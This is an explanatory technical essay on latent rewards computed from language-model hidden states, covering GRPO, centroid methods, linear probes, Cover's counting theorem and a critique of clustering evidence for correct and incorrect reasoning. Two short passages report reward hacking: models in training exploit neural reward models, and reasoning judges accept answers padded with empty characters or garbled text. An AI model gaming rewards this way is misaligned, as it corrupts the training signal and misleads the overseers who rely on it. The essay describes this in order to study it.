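# Whether Correct and Incorrect Reasoning Can Be Separated in a Language Model's Hidden States, Across Tasks

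## Hidden states, reasoning traces and rewards taken from them

Language models that solve problems in mathematics, science or programming usually write out intermediate steps before they give an answer. Training such a model by reinforcement learning, or picking the best of several answers from it, requires a way to score the answers. The score usually comes from a program that compares each answer with a known solution, or from a second language model that judges it. In 2025 and 2026 several research groups proposed computing the score from the vectors that the model computes while it generates the answer. Their methods assume that correct and incorrect reasoning produce vectors in different regions of space. That assumption can mean several things, and some of them are much easier to satisfy than others.

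### Hidden states

A language model handles text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a vector (a list of numbers) and passes the vector through a stack of layers. Each layer computes a new vector for every token from that token's own vector and, through a mechanism called attention, the vectors of earlier tokens. A hidden state is the vector for one token at one layer. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, write it as $h_{i,\ell}$, for token position $i$ and layer $\ell$. The model uses the last layer's vector at a given position to compute its probabilities for the next token.

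A reasoning trace is the text that a model generates on the way to an answer, together with the hidden states for that text. A trace of 2,000 tokens from a model with 28 layers has 56,000 hidden states, so any practical method has to discard nearly all of them. *CLUE* (Liang, Li and colleagues, 2025) subtracts each layer's state at the token where the reasoning starts from its state at the token where the reasoning ends, and keeps only the differences, as a matrix with one row per layer. *Silence the Judge* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) keeps only the last layer's state at the last token, a vector of 1,024 numbers.

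The case for the last token starts from attention. Each token can draw on the tokens before it and on none after it, so the last position is the only one that can draw on the whole trace. (That it *can* does not mean that it does. The model computes this vector to predict what comes next, which at the end of an answer is often just a marker that the text is over, and nothing in the architecture forces the vector to hold a verdict on the reasoning.)

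An experiment by Marks and Tegmark on LLaMA-2-13B provides some evidence that end positions do collect information. They gave the model a prompt that asked whether the statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" was true. Then they swapped in, one at a time, the hidden states the model had computed for the same prompt with Toronto in place of Chicago, and recorded how far each swap moved the prediction from "FALSE" towards "TRUE". Swaps had an effect in three places: over the city's name, over the last word and full stop of the statement, and at the very end of the prompt. A full stop carries no information about Canada by itself, so if changing its hidden state changes the prediction, that state must hold something gathered from the sentence before it.

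That was one short sentence, and the evidence for whole reasoning traces is less direct. Zhang and colleagues trained three small models on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, with rewards computed from either the last token's state or the average over all tokens. The models reached final accuracies of 61.3%, 73.9% and 82.3% with the last token, compared with 58.7%, 71.1% and 79.5% with the average. The last token did better for all three models, but these accuracies measure the model after training, not the hidden state itself, and they have no error bars. The choice of token can also confound the results. When Marks and Tegmark used the last word of a statement instead of the full stop, the largest differences between states sometimes reflected only which word it was. For example, statements that ended in "China" were grouped together whether they were true or false.

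### Rewards for groups of rollouts

A model picks each token at random, according to the probabilities the model assigns, so the same question can yield different answers on different tries. A rollout is one sampled answer with its trace, and a group is several rollouts for the same question. Reinforcement learning gives each rollout a numerical reward and adjusts the model to make high-reward rollouts more probable.

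The raw reward needs a baseline. A correct answer to a question that the model nearly always gets right is no reason to change much. An older algorithm, PPO (proximal policy optimization), estimates the baseline with a second network of about the same size as the model, which is expensive. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, which drops the second network and uses the group's own average. For a group of $G$ rollouts with rewards $r_1, \dots, r_G$, the advantage of rollout $i$ is

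$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}.$$

Every token in the rollout gets the same advantage. Training raises the probability of tokens with a positive advantage and lowers it for tokens with a negative one. A cap limits the size of each step, and a penalty discourages the model from moving too far from a reference copy. *DeepSeekMath* used groups of 64 rollouts. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), from the company DeepSeek-AI, applied the method to a much larger model and used groups of 16.

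In the original version, a trained reward model supplied the rewards. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) describes a simpler form, which gives 1 to an answer that a checker finds equivalent to the reference and 0 to any other. If two rollouts in a group of eight are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each incorrect one about −0.58. If four are correct, the advantages are +1 and −1. If only one is correct, its advantage is about +2.65. Dividing by the standard deviation therefore enlarges the advantages on questions that the model gets nearly all right or nearly all wrong, a bias that the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) points out. If all eight rewards are equal, every advantage is zero and the question contributes no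 learning signal. *RePO* (2025) lists this among GRPO's limitations.

The formula has two consequences for rewards taken from hidden states. First, only relative differences within the group matter, so adding 10 to every reward or doubling them all leaves the advantages unchanged. A reward for GRPO therefore need not be comparable between questions; it only has to put the rollouts for *one* question in a sensible order with sensible gaps. Second, a continuous score is almost never equal for all eight rollouts, so GRPO will make some more likely and others less likely even when all eight are correct or all eight are wrong. Zhang and colleagues count this denser signal as a benefit over 0/1 rewards, which it is if the differences among equally correct rollouts reflect something worth learning. Otherwise, the extra signal is noise.

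### What checkers and judges cost

*DeepSeek-R1* used rules to compute rewards for reasoning tasks. A program compared the final answer to a mathematics problem with the known solution, or ran generated code against test cases. A second rule rewarded output in the required format. DeepSeek-AI avoided neural reward models for these tasks because models in training learn to exploit them (reward hacking) and because retraining the reward models takes a lot of computation.

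Someone has to write the rules, and the rules need a reference answer. They also sometimes reject correct answers in an unexpected form, such as "180 minutes" where the reference has "3 hours". *From Accuracy to Robustness* (Huang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) measured how often this happens with three widely used mathematics checkers. When a checker accepted an answer, it was right more than 99% of the time. But the checkers accepted 86% of correct answers on average, and 78% on a harder dataset. On general science questions, one of them accepted 47%. The checkers also rejected a larger share of correct answers when a stronger model wrote them, so the training signal would get worse as a model improved.

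Huang and colleagues recovered part of the loss by having a 1.5-billion-parameter judge model recheck the answers that the rules had rejected. This raised the trained model's average score on six mathematics benchmarks from 55.0 to 57.3 and increased training time by 25.7%. They also found that some judges with extra training in verification did better on labelled examples but were easier to exploit during reinforcement learning. Judges that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict often accepted answers padded with empty characters or garbled text.

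Zhang and colleagues report a much larger overhead, with calls to GPT-4o as judge taking 58–63% of total training time. That figure depends heavily on their decision to cap the judge at two queries a second to simulate scarce resources. In their timings, a rule-based checker was about as fast as their hidden-state method (651 against 658 minutes per pass through the GSM8K training data, for the largest model). The hidden-state method therefore saves time only when compared with a judge. Its advantage over a rule-based checker must be that it needs no reference answer and no hand-written rules for when two answers are equivalent.

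### Latent rewards, and the two versions of the assumption

A latent reward is a score for a rollout computed from the model's hidden states rather than from its text or an outside checker. "Reward" is a slightly loose word for it, because some methods use the score only to choose among finished answers and leave the model unchanged. It comes in three forms:

- Distance to a centroid of unlabelled rollouts. A centroid is the mean, possibly weighted, of a set of vectors. Latent-GRPO, the method of Zhang and colleagues, computes one for each group and rewards rollouts that lie close to it.
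- Distance to centroids of labelled past traces. CLUE, from Liang and colleagues, averages earlier correct traces and earlier incorrect ones, and checks which of the two averages a new trace is nearer to.
- The output of a trained classifier. Du, Dong and Ning (2025), in *Latent Thinking Optimization*, train a small network to predict from hidden states whether the answer is correct, and call it a latent reward model.

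All three assume that correctness shows up in hidden-state space, but they do not assume the same thing.

The weak version of the assumption is that, across many rollouts for a single question, the hidden states of correct and incorrect rollouts differ enough to tell them apart. The difference may be specific to that question, and correct and incorrect rollouts for another question may differ along an unrelated direction.

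The strong version is that the same difference separates correct from incorrect rollouts across questions and, in its most ambitious form, across tasks, so that a rule learned from algebra problems would still work on law or chemistry. The strong version implies the weak one for every question it covers, but not the reverse.

Work on "truth directions" shows that a model's hidden states can separate true from false statements within each dataset without using the same direction across datasets. Marks and Tegmark asked whether one direction separates true from false factual statements, after critics had found that earlier classifiers failed on statements with the word "not". In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false claims of the form "x is larger than y" separated cleanly, and so did claims of the form "x is smaller than y", but in opposite directions. In the 70-billion-parameter model, the two kinds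 of claim shared a direction. Across all their datasets, the directions aligned "often, but not always". The datasets contained simple factual statements, which are quite different from a page of reasoning that may go wrong at any step.

Latent-GRPO uses a centroid of unlabelled rollouts, and it needs only the weak version of separability, within a group, because it computes a new centroid for every group and GRPO compares nothing across groups. Without labels, however, the geometry doesn't show which rollouts are correct, so the method also has to assume that correct rollouts sit near the centre and incorrect ones further out. That assumption looks doubtful if six of eight rollouts make the same mistake.

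Centroids of labelled traces require the difference between correct and incorrect reasoning to recur across questions, because the labels come from other questions. Liang and colleagues built their centroids from older problems, including those up to 2023 from AIME, an American mathematics competition. They applied them to the 2024 and 2025 competitions, which requires the difference to recur across questions, and to GPQA, a set of graduate-level questions from outside mathematics, which requires it to recur across tasks. A trained classifier also needs the difference to recur across questions if it is applied to new ones, and across tasks if it is to serve as a general scorer. Du and colleagues tested their classifiers on datasets they had not trained them on and saw gains, but write that they have not achieved full transfer.

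Zhang and colleagues show plots in which correct rollouts form a tight cluster and incorrect ones scatter. Each of these plots contains 1,000 rollouts for a single question, so it can support only the weak version, and only for that question.

### Measuring separation

Three measures recur in this literature. Accuracy is the share of traces that a method classifies correctly. Balanced accuracy is the mean of the method's accuracy on correct traces and its accuracy on incorrect traces. AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the probability that a randomly chosen correct trace scores higher than a randomly chosen incorrect one, with a tie counting as half. An AUROC of 0.5 is chance level, and 1 means that every correct trace scores higher than every incorrect one.

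For example, a set of ten traces might contain eight correct ones, with scores of 0.95, 0.90, 0.85, 0.80, 0.75, 0.70, 0.65 and 0.40, and two incorrect ones, with scores of 0.60 and 0.30. A method that labels every trace above 0.5 "correct" assigns the right label to seven of the eight correct traces and one of the two incorrect ones.

| Measure | Calculation | This method | Label everything "correct" |
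|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | (7 + 1) / 10 | 80% | 80% |
| Balanced accuracy | (87.5% + 50%) / 2 | 68.75% | 50% |
| AUROC | 15 of 16 pairs in the right order | 0.94 | 0.5 |

Judged by accuracy alone, the method is indistinguishable from one that ignores the traces. AUROC looks better than balanced accuracy here because it doesn't depend on a threshold. The scores rank the traces well, but 0.5 was a poor threshold.

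The same thing happens with real data. Liang and colleagues report an accuracy of 81.1% for CLUE on AIME 2024 answers from Polaris-4B, a 4-billion-parameter reasoning model. About 79% of those answers were correct, so calling all of them correct would have been nearly as accurate. CLUE identified 89.5% of the correct answers but only 51.3% of the incorrect ones, for a balanced accuracy of 70.4%. GPT-4o, judging the answers without the reasoning, had lower accuracy (80.1%) but higher balanced accuracy (73.7%). On the 2025 problems, CLUE scored higher on both measures.

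AUROC also has a gap, because its definition does not specify where the two traces come from. If both are rollouts for the same question, AUROC is evidence about the weak version of the assumption. If they can come from anywhere in a dataset, most pairs compare a correct answer to one question with an incorrect answer to another, so a score that only measured how easy each question was would get a high AUROC.

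## What it means for correct and incorrect traces to be separable

In papers on latent rewards, "separable" can mean that a flat boundary divides correct traces from incorrect ones, that each trace lies closer to the average of its own group than to the average of the other, or that an algorithm can tell the two groups apart without labels. A few lines of algebra connect these properties. Here a trace is a single vector $h$ of $d$ numbers, such as the last layer's hidden state at the last token.

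### One hyperplane

Correct and incorrect traces are linearly separable if some vector $w$ and number $b$ make the score $w \cdot h + b$ positive for every correct trace and negative for every incorrect one. The points where the score is zero form a hyperplane between the two groups, which is a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it, such as a line in a plane. The vector $w$ is the direction of separation, and $b$ sets the threshold along it. Moving $h$ at right angles to $w$ doesn't change the score.

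Real data rarely separate perfectly, so researchers look for the hyperplane that comes closest. Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, do this with logistic regression. They label each trace $y_i = +1$ if the answer is correct and $-1$ if not, and minimise

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log\left(1 + e^{-y_i (w \cdot h_i + b)}\right) + \frac{\lambda}{2}\lVert w \rVert^2.$$

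The first term is small when traces lie on their own side of the boundary and far from it. The second term penalises large weights, which makes the probe less likely to fit small quirks of the training data.

The definition leaves open which traces one hyperplane has to separate. For questions $q$, there are three possibilities:

- Every question has its own direction and threshold, $w_q$ and $b_q$. This is the weak version of the assumption behind latent rewards.
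- All questions share a direction $w$, but the threshold $b_q$ varies.
- All questions share both $w$ and $b$.

A probe can separate correct from incorrect rollouts within each question but not across questions. Suppose it scores the correct rollout 5 and the incorrect one 4 on one question, and the correct rollout 1 and the incorrect one 0 on another. The AUROC within each question is 1, but no single threshold separates correct from incorrect rollouts across both. The pooled AUROC is only 0.75, because the correct rollout that scored 1 ranks below the incorrect one that scored 4. These scores would work well as a reward in GRPO, which compares rollouts only within a group, but poorly in a tool that has to decide whether one answer to a new question is right.

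### The nearest centroid

The nearest-centroid rule needs less fitting. Average the correct traces to get $\mu_+$ and the incorrect ones to get $\mu_-$, then call a new trace correct if it lies closer to $\mu_+$. With Euclidean distance, the condition is

$$\lVert h - \mu_+ \rVert^2 < \lVert h - \mu_- \rVert^2.$$

Both sides contain $\lVert h \rVert^2$, which cancels. What remains is

$$(\mu_+ - \mu_-) \cdot \left(h - \frac{\mu_+ + \mu_-}{2}\right) > 0.$$

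So the rule is a linear classifier with direction $w = \mu_+ - \mu_-$ and its threshold at the midpoint between the centroids. If it classifies every trace correctly, the traces are linearly separable. They may still be linearly separable if it doesn't, because the rule tries only one hyperplane.

How good is that one hyperplane? Suppose that each class forms a Gaussian cloud. A covariance matrix $\Sigma$ describes the cloud's shape: how much each coordinate varies, and which coordinates vary together. The textbook chapter *Discriminant Analysis* explains that the best boundary is flat if the two clouds have the same covariance and quadratic, so generally curved, if they don't. It calls equal covariance "a strong restriction". Even under that restriction, the best direction is

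$$w = \Sigma^{-1}(\mu_+ - \mu_-),$$

which generally differs from $\mu_+ - \mu_-$. The two directions agree only if the difference between the means is an eigenvector of $\Sigma$, a direction that $\Sigma$ stretches but doesn't turn. The standard way to guarantee this is to assume $\Sigma = \sigma^2 I$, so that the clouds are round, with the same variance in every direction and no correlations. The midpoint threshold also maximises accuracy only if correct and incorrect traces are equally common. (For balanced accuracy, the midpoint is right whatever the proportions.)

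The nearest-centroid rule can be much less accurate than the best linear rule. Suppose the class means are (1, 1) and (−1, −1), and both classes have a standard deviation of 10 horizontally and 1 vertically. The nearest-centroid rule weights the two coordinates equally, so the horizontal noise hides most of the vertical signal and accuracy is 58%. The best linear rule nearly ignores the horizontal coordinate and gets 84%. Slides for Chalmers' *MSA220/MVE440 Statistical Learning*, a university course, also use flower measurements to show that a good rule has to account for both the spread and the shape of each class.

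A standard fix, which the notebook *reduced rank linear discriminant analysis* describes as "sphering" the data, is to rescale the space until the covariance within each class is the identity matrix, and then compare distances to the centroids. That covariance is hard to estimate for hidden states. For vectors of 1,024 numbers, the matrix has 524,800 distinct entries, far more than anyone can estimate reliably from a few hundred labelled traces without further assumptions. A plain nearest-centroid rule avoids the problem by assuming that each class spreads equally in all directions, which may not be true.

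### Distance on the unit sphere

Latent-GRPO, from Zhang and colleagues, uses its IRCE algorithm to estimate one centroid instead of two, and relies on correct rollouts forming a dense core around it. A cut-off on distance from this centroid gives a spherical boundary rather than a hyperplane.

But the method first rescales every hidden state to length 1, and it does the same to the centroid $\mu$. On the unit sphere,

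$$\lVert h - \mu \rVert^2 = \lVert h \rVert^2 + \lVert \mu \rVert^2 - 2\, h \cdot \mu = 2 - 2\, h \cdot \mu.$$

Distance therefore decreases as the dot product increases, so being closer than $r$ to the centroid is equivalent to $h \cdot \mu > 1 - r^2/2$, which is a linear rule with $w = \mu$. The correct core is a cap on the sphere, and a flat cut can separate it from the errors even if they surround it on every side along the surface.

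For one GSM8K question, Zhang and colleagues report average distances from the centroid of 0.249 for correct rollouts and 1.029 for incorrect ones. If these are distances on the unit sphere, they correspond to angles of about 14° and 62°. The gap is wide, but averages alone can't establish that a threshold would separate every correct rollout from every incorrect one.

Correct traces in a dense core and errors scattered around it are therefore linearly separable if some cut-off on distance from the centroid divides them. This is separability *within a question*, because the direction $w$ is the centroid of that question's rollouts, and another question's centroid may lie in a very different part of the sphere.

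### Clusters that an algorithm finds without labels

Traces are clusterable here if an algorithm can recover the division into correct and incorrect without labels. The usual choice is K-means, which starts with $K$ provisional centres. It assigns each point to the nearest centre, moves each centre to the mean of its points, and repeats these two steps until nothing changes. The goal is to minimise the total squared distance between points and their centres, but the algorithm can stop before reaching the best solution.

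With $K = 2$, clusterability is stricter than the other two properties. Suppose K-means ends with all correct traces in one cluster and all incorrect traces in the other. The cluster centres are then $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$, and every trace is nearest to the centre of its own cluster, so the nearest-centroid rule classifies every trace correctly. Because that rule's decision boundary is a hyperplane, the traces are also linearly separable. However, the nearest-centroid rule can misclassify traces that are linearly separable, and K-means can mix correct and incorrect traces even when the nearest-centroid rule classifies them all correctly.

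Clustering also doesn't show which cluster contains the correct traces. Zhang and colleagues tried K-means with $K = 2$ as an alternative to their centroid, with one "quality" and one "non-quality" cluster in each group. K-means returns two clusters even when all eight rollouts in a group are correct.

### Why a perfect fit to the training data can mean nothing

With enough dimensions, a hyperplane can separate almost any set of points under any labelling. Thomas Cover analysed such classifiers in *Classification and Generalization Capabilities of Linear Threshold Units* (1964), and in 1965 he published a theorem that gives the number of labellings a hyperplane can separate.

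Take $p$ points in $N$ dimensions. There are $2^p$ ways to label each point "correct" or "incorrect". Let $C(p, N)$ be the number of labellings that some hyperplane through the origin can separate. The theorem assumes that the points are in general position, meaning that any $N$ or fewer of them are linearly independent. Orhan (2014), in *Cover's Function Counting Theorem (1965)*, gives a short proof that works by adding one point at a time:

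1. For some of the labellings already counted, a separating hyperplane can pass exactly through the new point. Tilting it very slightly one way or the other gives the new point either label, so each of these labellings turns into two.
2. For the rest, every separating hyperplane leaves the new point on the same side. Each of these turns into one.
3. Forcing a hyperplane through a given point uses up one dimension, so step 1 applies to $C(p, N-1)$ labellings.

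Hence

$$C(p+1, N) = C(p, N) + C(p, N-1), \qquad C(p, N) = 2\sum_{i=0}^{N-1}\binom{p-1}{i}.$$

A probe also has a threshold $b$, which acts as one extra dimension, so $N = d + 1$ for hidden states of $d$ numbers. *Brains and pseudorandom generators* (2013) states the count in this form, as an upper limit for any set of points. For example, four points in a plane have 16 labellings, and the formula gives $2(1 + 3 + 3) = 14$. If the points are the corners of a rectangle, the two impossible labellings give one diagonal pair of corners one label and the other pair the other label.

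Rotondo, Cosentino Lagomarsino and Gherardi (2019) point out in *Counting the learnable functions of structured data* that the share of separable labellings of $p$ points in $N$ dimensions is 1 when $p \le N$, is exactly one half when $p = 2N$, and falls towards zero as more points are added.

Hidden states have so many dimensions that a hyperplane can separate a small set of traces however they are labelled. A group of eight rollouts with 1,024-dimensional states has 256 possible labellings, and a hyperplane can separate every one of them, including labels from coin flips. It can also separate every labelling of 1,000 such rollouts. Azizian and colleagues work with 3,584-dimensional states, where a hyperplane can separate every labelling of up to 3,585 traces and half of all labellings of 7,170. Fitting a hyperplane to a few hundred traces and finding that it separates them perfectly therefore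 shows nothing about correctness.

The proof also explains why such a fit is no help with new traces. Step 1 counts the labellings for which the new point could get either label, and when $p < N$ that is all of them. Häberle and Bölcskei (2026), in *Function-Counting Theory for Low-Dimensional Data Structures*, call this ambiguous generalisation. A hyperplane that separates eight rollouts perfectly is compatible with either answer for the ninth. (In practice, logistic regression does settle on one answer, because the penalty on large weights selects one hyperplane among the many that fit. Whether it is the right answer is then an empirical matter.)

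The assumption of general position may well fail for hidden states. Häberle and Bölcskei note that it usually fails when data concentrate on low-dimensional structures, as hidden states may. If all the points lie in a smaller subspace, then, according to *Statistical learning theory of structured data* (2020), Cover's count applies with the smaller dimension. Häberle and Bölcskei extend this to data made of several pieces and find that half of all labellings become inseparable when the number of points reaches twice the smallest dimension spanned by any piece. If hidden states for some task spanned only 50 dimensions, a perfect fit to 1,000 traces would be very surprising under random labels, and so would be good evidence. But one would have to measure the dimension first, and it's much easier to test the hyperplane on traces outside the training set.

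Which traces to hold out depends on the claim. Holding out some of the rollouts for one question tests separation within that question. Testing separation across questions requires holding out whole questions, and testing it across tasks requires holding out whole tasks. A random split of a pooled dataset tests neither, because rollouts for the same question end up in both the training and test sets. If most rollouts for a question share a label, a probe can then do well by detecting which question a trace belongs to.

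Cover's count is no objection to Latent-GRPO's centroids, since the method never sees the labels and can't bend a boundary to fit them.

### Four examples in two dimensions

The first three examples below have two tasks, A and B. The coordinates are the centres of small, equally large clouds of traces.

| Example | A, correct | A, incorrect | B, correct | B, incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) Distant tasks | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (5, 1) | (5, −1) |
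| (b) Orthogonal directions | (1, 0) | (−1, 0) | (0, 1) | (0, −1) |
| (c) Opposed directions | (−5, 1) | (−5, −1) | (5, −1) | (5, 1) |

In example (a), the horizontal line $y = 0$ separates correct from incorrect traces for both tasks, and a linear probe finds it easily. K-means with $K = 2$ groups the traces by task instead. Splitting the four centres by task leaves each one at a squared distance of 1 from its cluster's mean, for a total of 4, while splitting them by correctness gives a total of 100. The algorithm is working as intended, since task is the most prominent division in the data.

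Azizian and colleagues saw something similar in real hidden states. They plotted states from a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on seven datasets and found that most of the datasets formed distinct clusters, with the difference between right and wrong answers secondary. (They used t-SNE, a technique that preserves neighbourhoods better than distances, so the gaps in such a plot are not measurements.)

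The nearest-centroid rule also works in example (a), as long as both tasks have the same share of correct answers. Suppose instead that 90% of A's traces are correct and only 10% of B's, with equally many traces from each. The centroids move to (−4, 1) and (4, −1), and the boundary between them tilts so far that it classifies every trace from A as correct and every trace from B as incorrect. Pooled over both tasks, accuracy and balanced accuracy are both 90%, but within either task, balanced accuracy is 50%. The rule now separates only the tasks, even though a hyperplane exists that perfectly separates correct from incorrect traces.

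In example (b), the directions for the two tasks are at right angles. A probe fitted to task A has $w = (1, 0)$ and gives every trace from B a score of about 0, unrelated to correctness, so its AUROC on B is 0.5. But a probe fitted to both tasks can use $w = (1, 1)$, which scores every correct centre at +1 and every incorrect one at −1. This probe works on both tasks even though they share no direction. If a third task had a direction at right angles to both, the joint probe would be at chance on it.

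A probe that succeeds on a mixture of tasks may therefore be only the sum of several unrelated probes. Azizian and colleagues found that a probe fitted to all seven datasets did about as well as the sum of seven separate probes. They also found that performance dropped substantially when they left the target dataset out of the training mixture, which is the better evidence that the probes' directions are orthogonal. They take the first result as evidence of orthogonality because, they argue, overlapping directions would have interfered with one another. This argument is weaker because only opposed directions would interfere. Directions that overlap positively would reinforce each other, and seven identical probes would add up to the same probe.

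Adding unrelated directions also weakens the separation. If the clouds are round and equally wide, the gap between correct and incorrect, in units of the noise, shrinks by a factor of $\sqrt{k}$ when one probe has to serve $k$ orthogonal tasks equally. That is a loss of 29% for two tasks and 62% for seven. The joint probe of Azizian and colleagues performed only slightly worse than the separate ones, so their data can't match this simple model exactly. Perhaps some of the directions overlap, or each task varies little along the directions that the others use.

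In example (c), correctness points up for task A and down for task B, as it did for Marks and Tegmark's "larger than" and "smaller than" statements. No hyperplane can separate correct from incorrect here. The midpoint between the two correct centres is (0, 0), and so is the midpoint between the two incorrect ones. A linear score that was positive at both correct centres would have to be positive at (0, 0), and one that was negative at both incorrect centres would have to be negative there. (This is one of the two labellings of a rectangle that Cover's formula excludes.)

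The traces still contain everything needed to classify them. Given the task as an extra input, a classifier can use $y$ for A and $-y$ for B. The horizontal position also identifies the task, so a classifier can do without that input by using the product $xy$, which is −5 at both correct centres and 5 at both incorrect ones. This rule is not linear in $x$ and $y$, so a failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is absent.

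A transfer test distinguishes the two cases. A probe trained on task A that uses only the vertical coordinate has an AUROC on task B of 0.5 in example (b) and near 0 in example (c). An AUROC near 0 is as informative as one near 1, since flipping the probe's sign converts one into the other. Intermediate angles between the two tasks' directions give intermediate AUROCs. If the clouds are round and equally wide, and the signals are equally strong, a transferred probe keeps a fraction of the gap equal to the cosine of the angle. For a probe with an AUROC of 0.92 on its own task, a cosine of 0.5 gives an AUROC of 0.76 on the other, which is considerably worse but well above chance.

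Example (d) needs only one task. Correct traces fill a small disc of radius 0.5 around the origin, and errors lie evenly on a circle of radius 3. Any line that has the whole disc on one side also has many errors on that side, so no hyperplane works. A distance threshold anywhere between 0.5 and 3 works perfectly. The two class means coincide, which leaves the nearest-centroid rule with no direction at all: the whole difference lies in the spread. Every linear score has an AUROC of exactly 0.5, by symmetry. (Balanced accuracy can mislead here. A vertical line at $x = -0.5$ keeps all the correct traces on its right and has 45% of the errors on its left, for a balanced accuracy of about 72%.)

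This arrangement can exist only if the vectors have different lengths. On the unit sphere, the squared distance from $h$ to a unit centroid $\mu$ is $2 - 2\,h \cdot \mu$, so any distance threshold around the centroid is also a linear boundary. But rescaling example (d) to unit length wouldn't make it linearly separable, because the correct disc would spread over the whole circle, on top of the errors. Moving the disc away from the origin helps only partly. If the disc and the ring are both centred on (10, 0), the errors at (7, 0) and (13, 0) lie in the same direction as the centre of the disc, so rescaling makes all three points identical.

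## Centroids computed from a group of unlabelled answers

Latent-GRPO rewards rollouts for being close to their group's centre, which works only if the correct rollouts lie close together and the centre lies among them. Most of the evidence from Zhang and colleagues concerns the first condition. The second holds when most of the rollouts are correct but can fail otherwise.

### From eight hidden states to eight rewards

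The centre comes from an algorithm named Iterative Robust Centroid Estimation, or IRCE. For a group of eight rollouts, it works like this:

1. Take the last layer's hidden state at the last token of each rollout and divide it by its own length. The results, $\tilde h_1, \dots, \tilde h_8$, all lie on the unit sphere and differ only in direction.
2. Average the eight vectors and rescale the average to length 1. This is the first centroid, $\mu$.
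3. Measure each rollout's distance from the centroid, $d_i = \lVert \tilde h_i - \mu \rVert$, and let $\sigma$ be the standard deviation of the eight distances, plus a tiny constant.
4. Give each rollout the weight $w_i \propto e^{-d_i^2 / 2\sigma^2}$, so that distant rollouts count for little. Compute the weighted average and rescale it to length 1. This is the new centroid.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until the centroid stops moving, or at most five times in total.
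6. Reward each rollout with its negative distance from the final centroid, rescaled so that the best rollout in the group gets 1 and the worst gets 0:

$$R_i = \frac{d_{\max} - d_i}{d_{\max} - d_{\min}}.$$

(The published settings also include a temperature of 0.5, but none of the formulas contains one.)

The repeated weighting protects the centroid from outliers. If seven states point in the same direction and an eighth is at right angles to them, the plain average is 8° away from the seven, while IRCE's centroid is less than 0.1° away.

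The rescaling in step 6 makes almost no difference in GRPO, because shifting or rescaling a whole group's rewards leaves the advantages unchanged. Zhang and colleagues, however, say that it prevents exploding gradients and keeps training stable.

GRPO's normalisation already magnifies small differences. Suppose eight rollouts end in states at right angles to each other, except that one state has a cosine of 0.1 with each of the others. That rollout is only slightly more typical than the rest, but it gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, so its advantage is +2.65 and theirs are −0.38. The advantages would be the same if a checker had marked one of the eight answers correct.

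### Other ways to find the centre

Zhang and colleagues compared IRCE with three simpler or more standard scorers:

- *Mean pool* stops after step 2 and uses the plain average as the centroid.
- *K-means* with $K = 2$ scores each rollout by its distance from the centre of the "quality" cluster. (The description doesn't give a rule for choosing that cluster.)
- *Eigenvector centrality* builds a matrix $A$ of the cosine similarities between rollouts and uses the entries of its principal eigenvector as the scores.

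The methods have more in common than their names suggest. With mean pool, the centroid is the sum of the eight unit vectors divided by the length $L$ of that sum, so

$$\tilde h_i \cdot \mu = \frac{1}{L} \sum_{j} \tilde h_i \cdot \tilde h_j.$$

On the unit sphere, a larger dot product means a smaller distance, so mean pool ranks rollouts by their total similarity to the group. Eigenvector centrality solves $v_i = \frac{1}{\lambda}\sum_j A_{ij} v_j$, which is the same sum with each similarity weighted by the other rollout's centrality. IRCE also gives central rollouts more weight, through the distances in step 4. All three methods measure how typical a rollout is of its group, without using any information about correctness.

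The comparison was on GSM8K, with the accuracy of the trained model as the outcome:

| Scorer | Qwen3-0.6B | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean pool | 57.12% | 68.45% | 77.89% |
| K-means | 58.85% | 70.12% | 79.23% |
| Eigenvector centrality | 59.43% | 71.56% | 80.56% |
| IRCE | 61.25% | 73.88% | 82.34% |

The methods rank in the same order for all three models, which is some evidence that the order is real, but the gaps between adjacent methods are small. The validation set has 1,000 questions, so an accuracy of around 80% has a standard error of roughly one percentage point from the choice of questions alone. Training also varies from run to run. IRCE's lead over mean pool (4.45 points for the largest model) is more convincing than its lead over eigenvector centrality (1.78 points).

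For the largest model, IRCE took 658 minutes per pass through the data and mean pool took 682, even though IRCE first computes the mean-pool centroid and then does more work. The difference must come from something other than the scorer, perhaps the length of the answers or the load on the machine.

### The clustering evidence

The average distances of 0.249 for correct rollouts and 1.029 for incorrect ones come from 1,000 rollouts for one GSM8K question. Zhang and colleagues used GPT-4o to grade them, although GSM8K comes with reference answers. They counted 913 as correct and 34 as incorrect, leaving 53 in neither group.

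These averages can't show that errors scatter. Because 913 of the 1,000 rollouts are correct, the centroid must lie near the correct ones, and anything different from them will be far away. If all 34 incorrect rollouts had made the same mistake and formed a tight cluster 62° away, their average distance would still have been about 1.0. The plot does suggest that errors scatter, but it reduces 1,024 dimensions to the two with the most variation, and the correct rollouts strongly influence which two those are.

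A bigger problem is that the correct answer to this question is also the most common one. The core could be dense because its rollouts are correct or because they all give the same answer. Separating these explanations requires a question on which the model usually gives the same wrong answer. The wrong rollouts should form a dense core of their own if agreement makes rollouts cluster, and scatter if correctness does.

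Zhang and colleagues provide further plots for models of different sizes on ScienceQA (science questions), ARB (advanced problems) and MATH (competition mathematics), again with one question per plot. They count rollouts with GPT-4o scores above 0.7 as correct and those with scores below 0.3 as incorrect. In every plot the core consists of correct rollouts, so these plots can't distinguish between the two explanations either.

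They also tested groups of eight, the size used in training. In one group, the ranking by distance had a Spearman correlation of 0.927 with the ranking by external scores, where 1 means the rankings are identical. That figure is the maximum, and it comes from one of three groups that they chose as representative. About one in 900 random orderings of eight items has a correlation of 0.929 or more with a given order, so searching a few thousand groups would turn up such a value by luck. The average over all groups would be much more informative.

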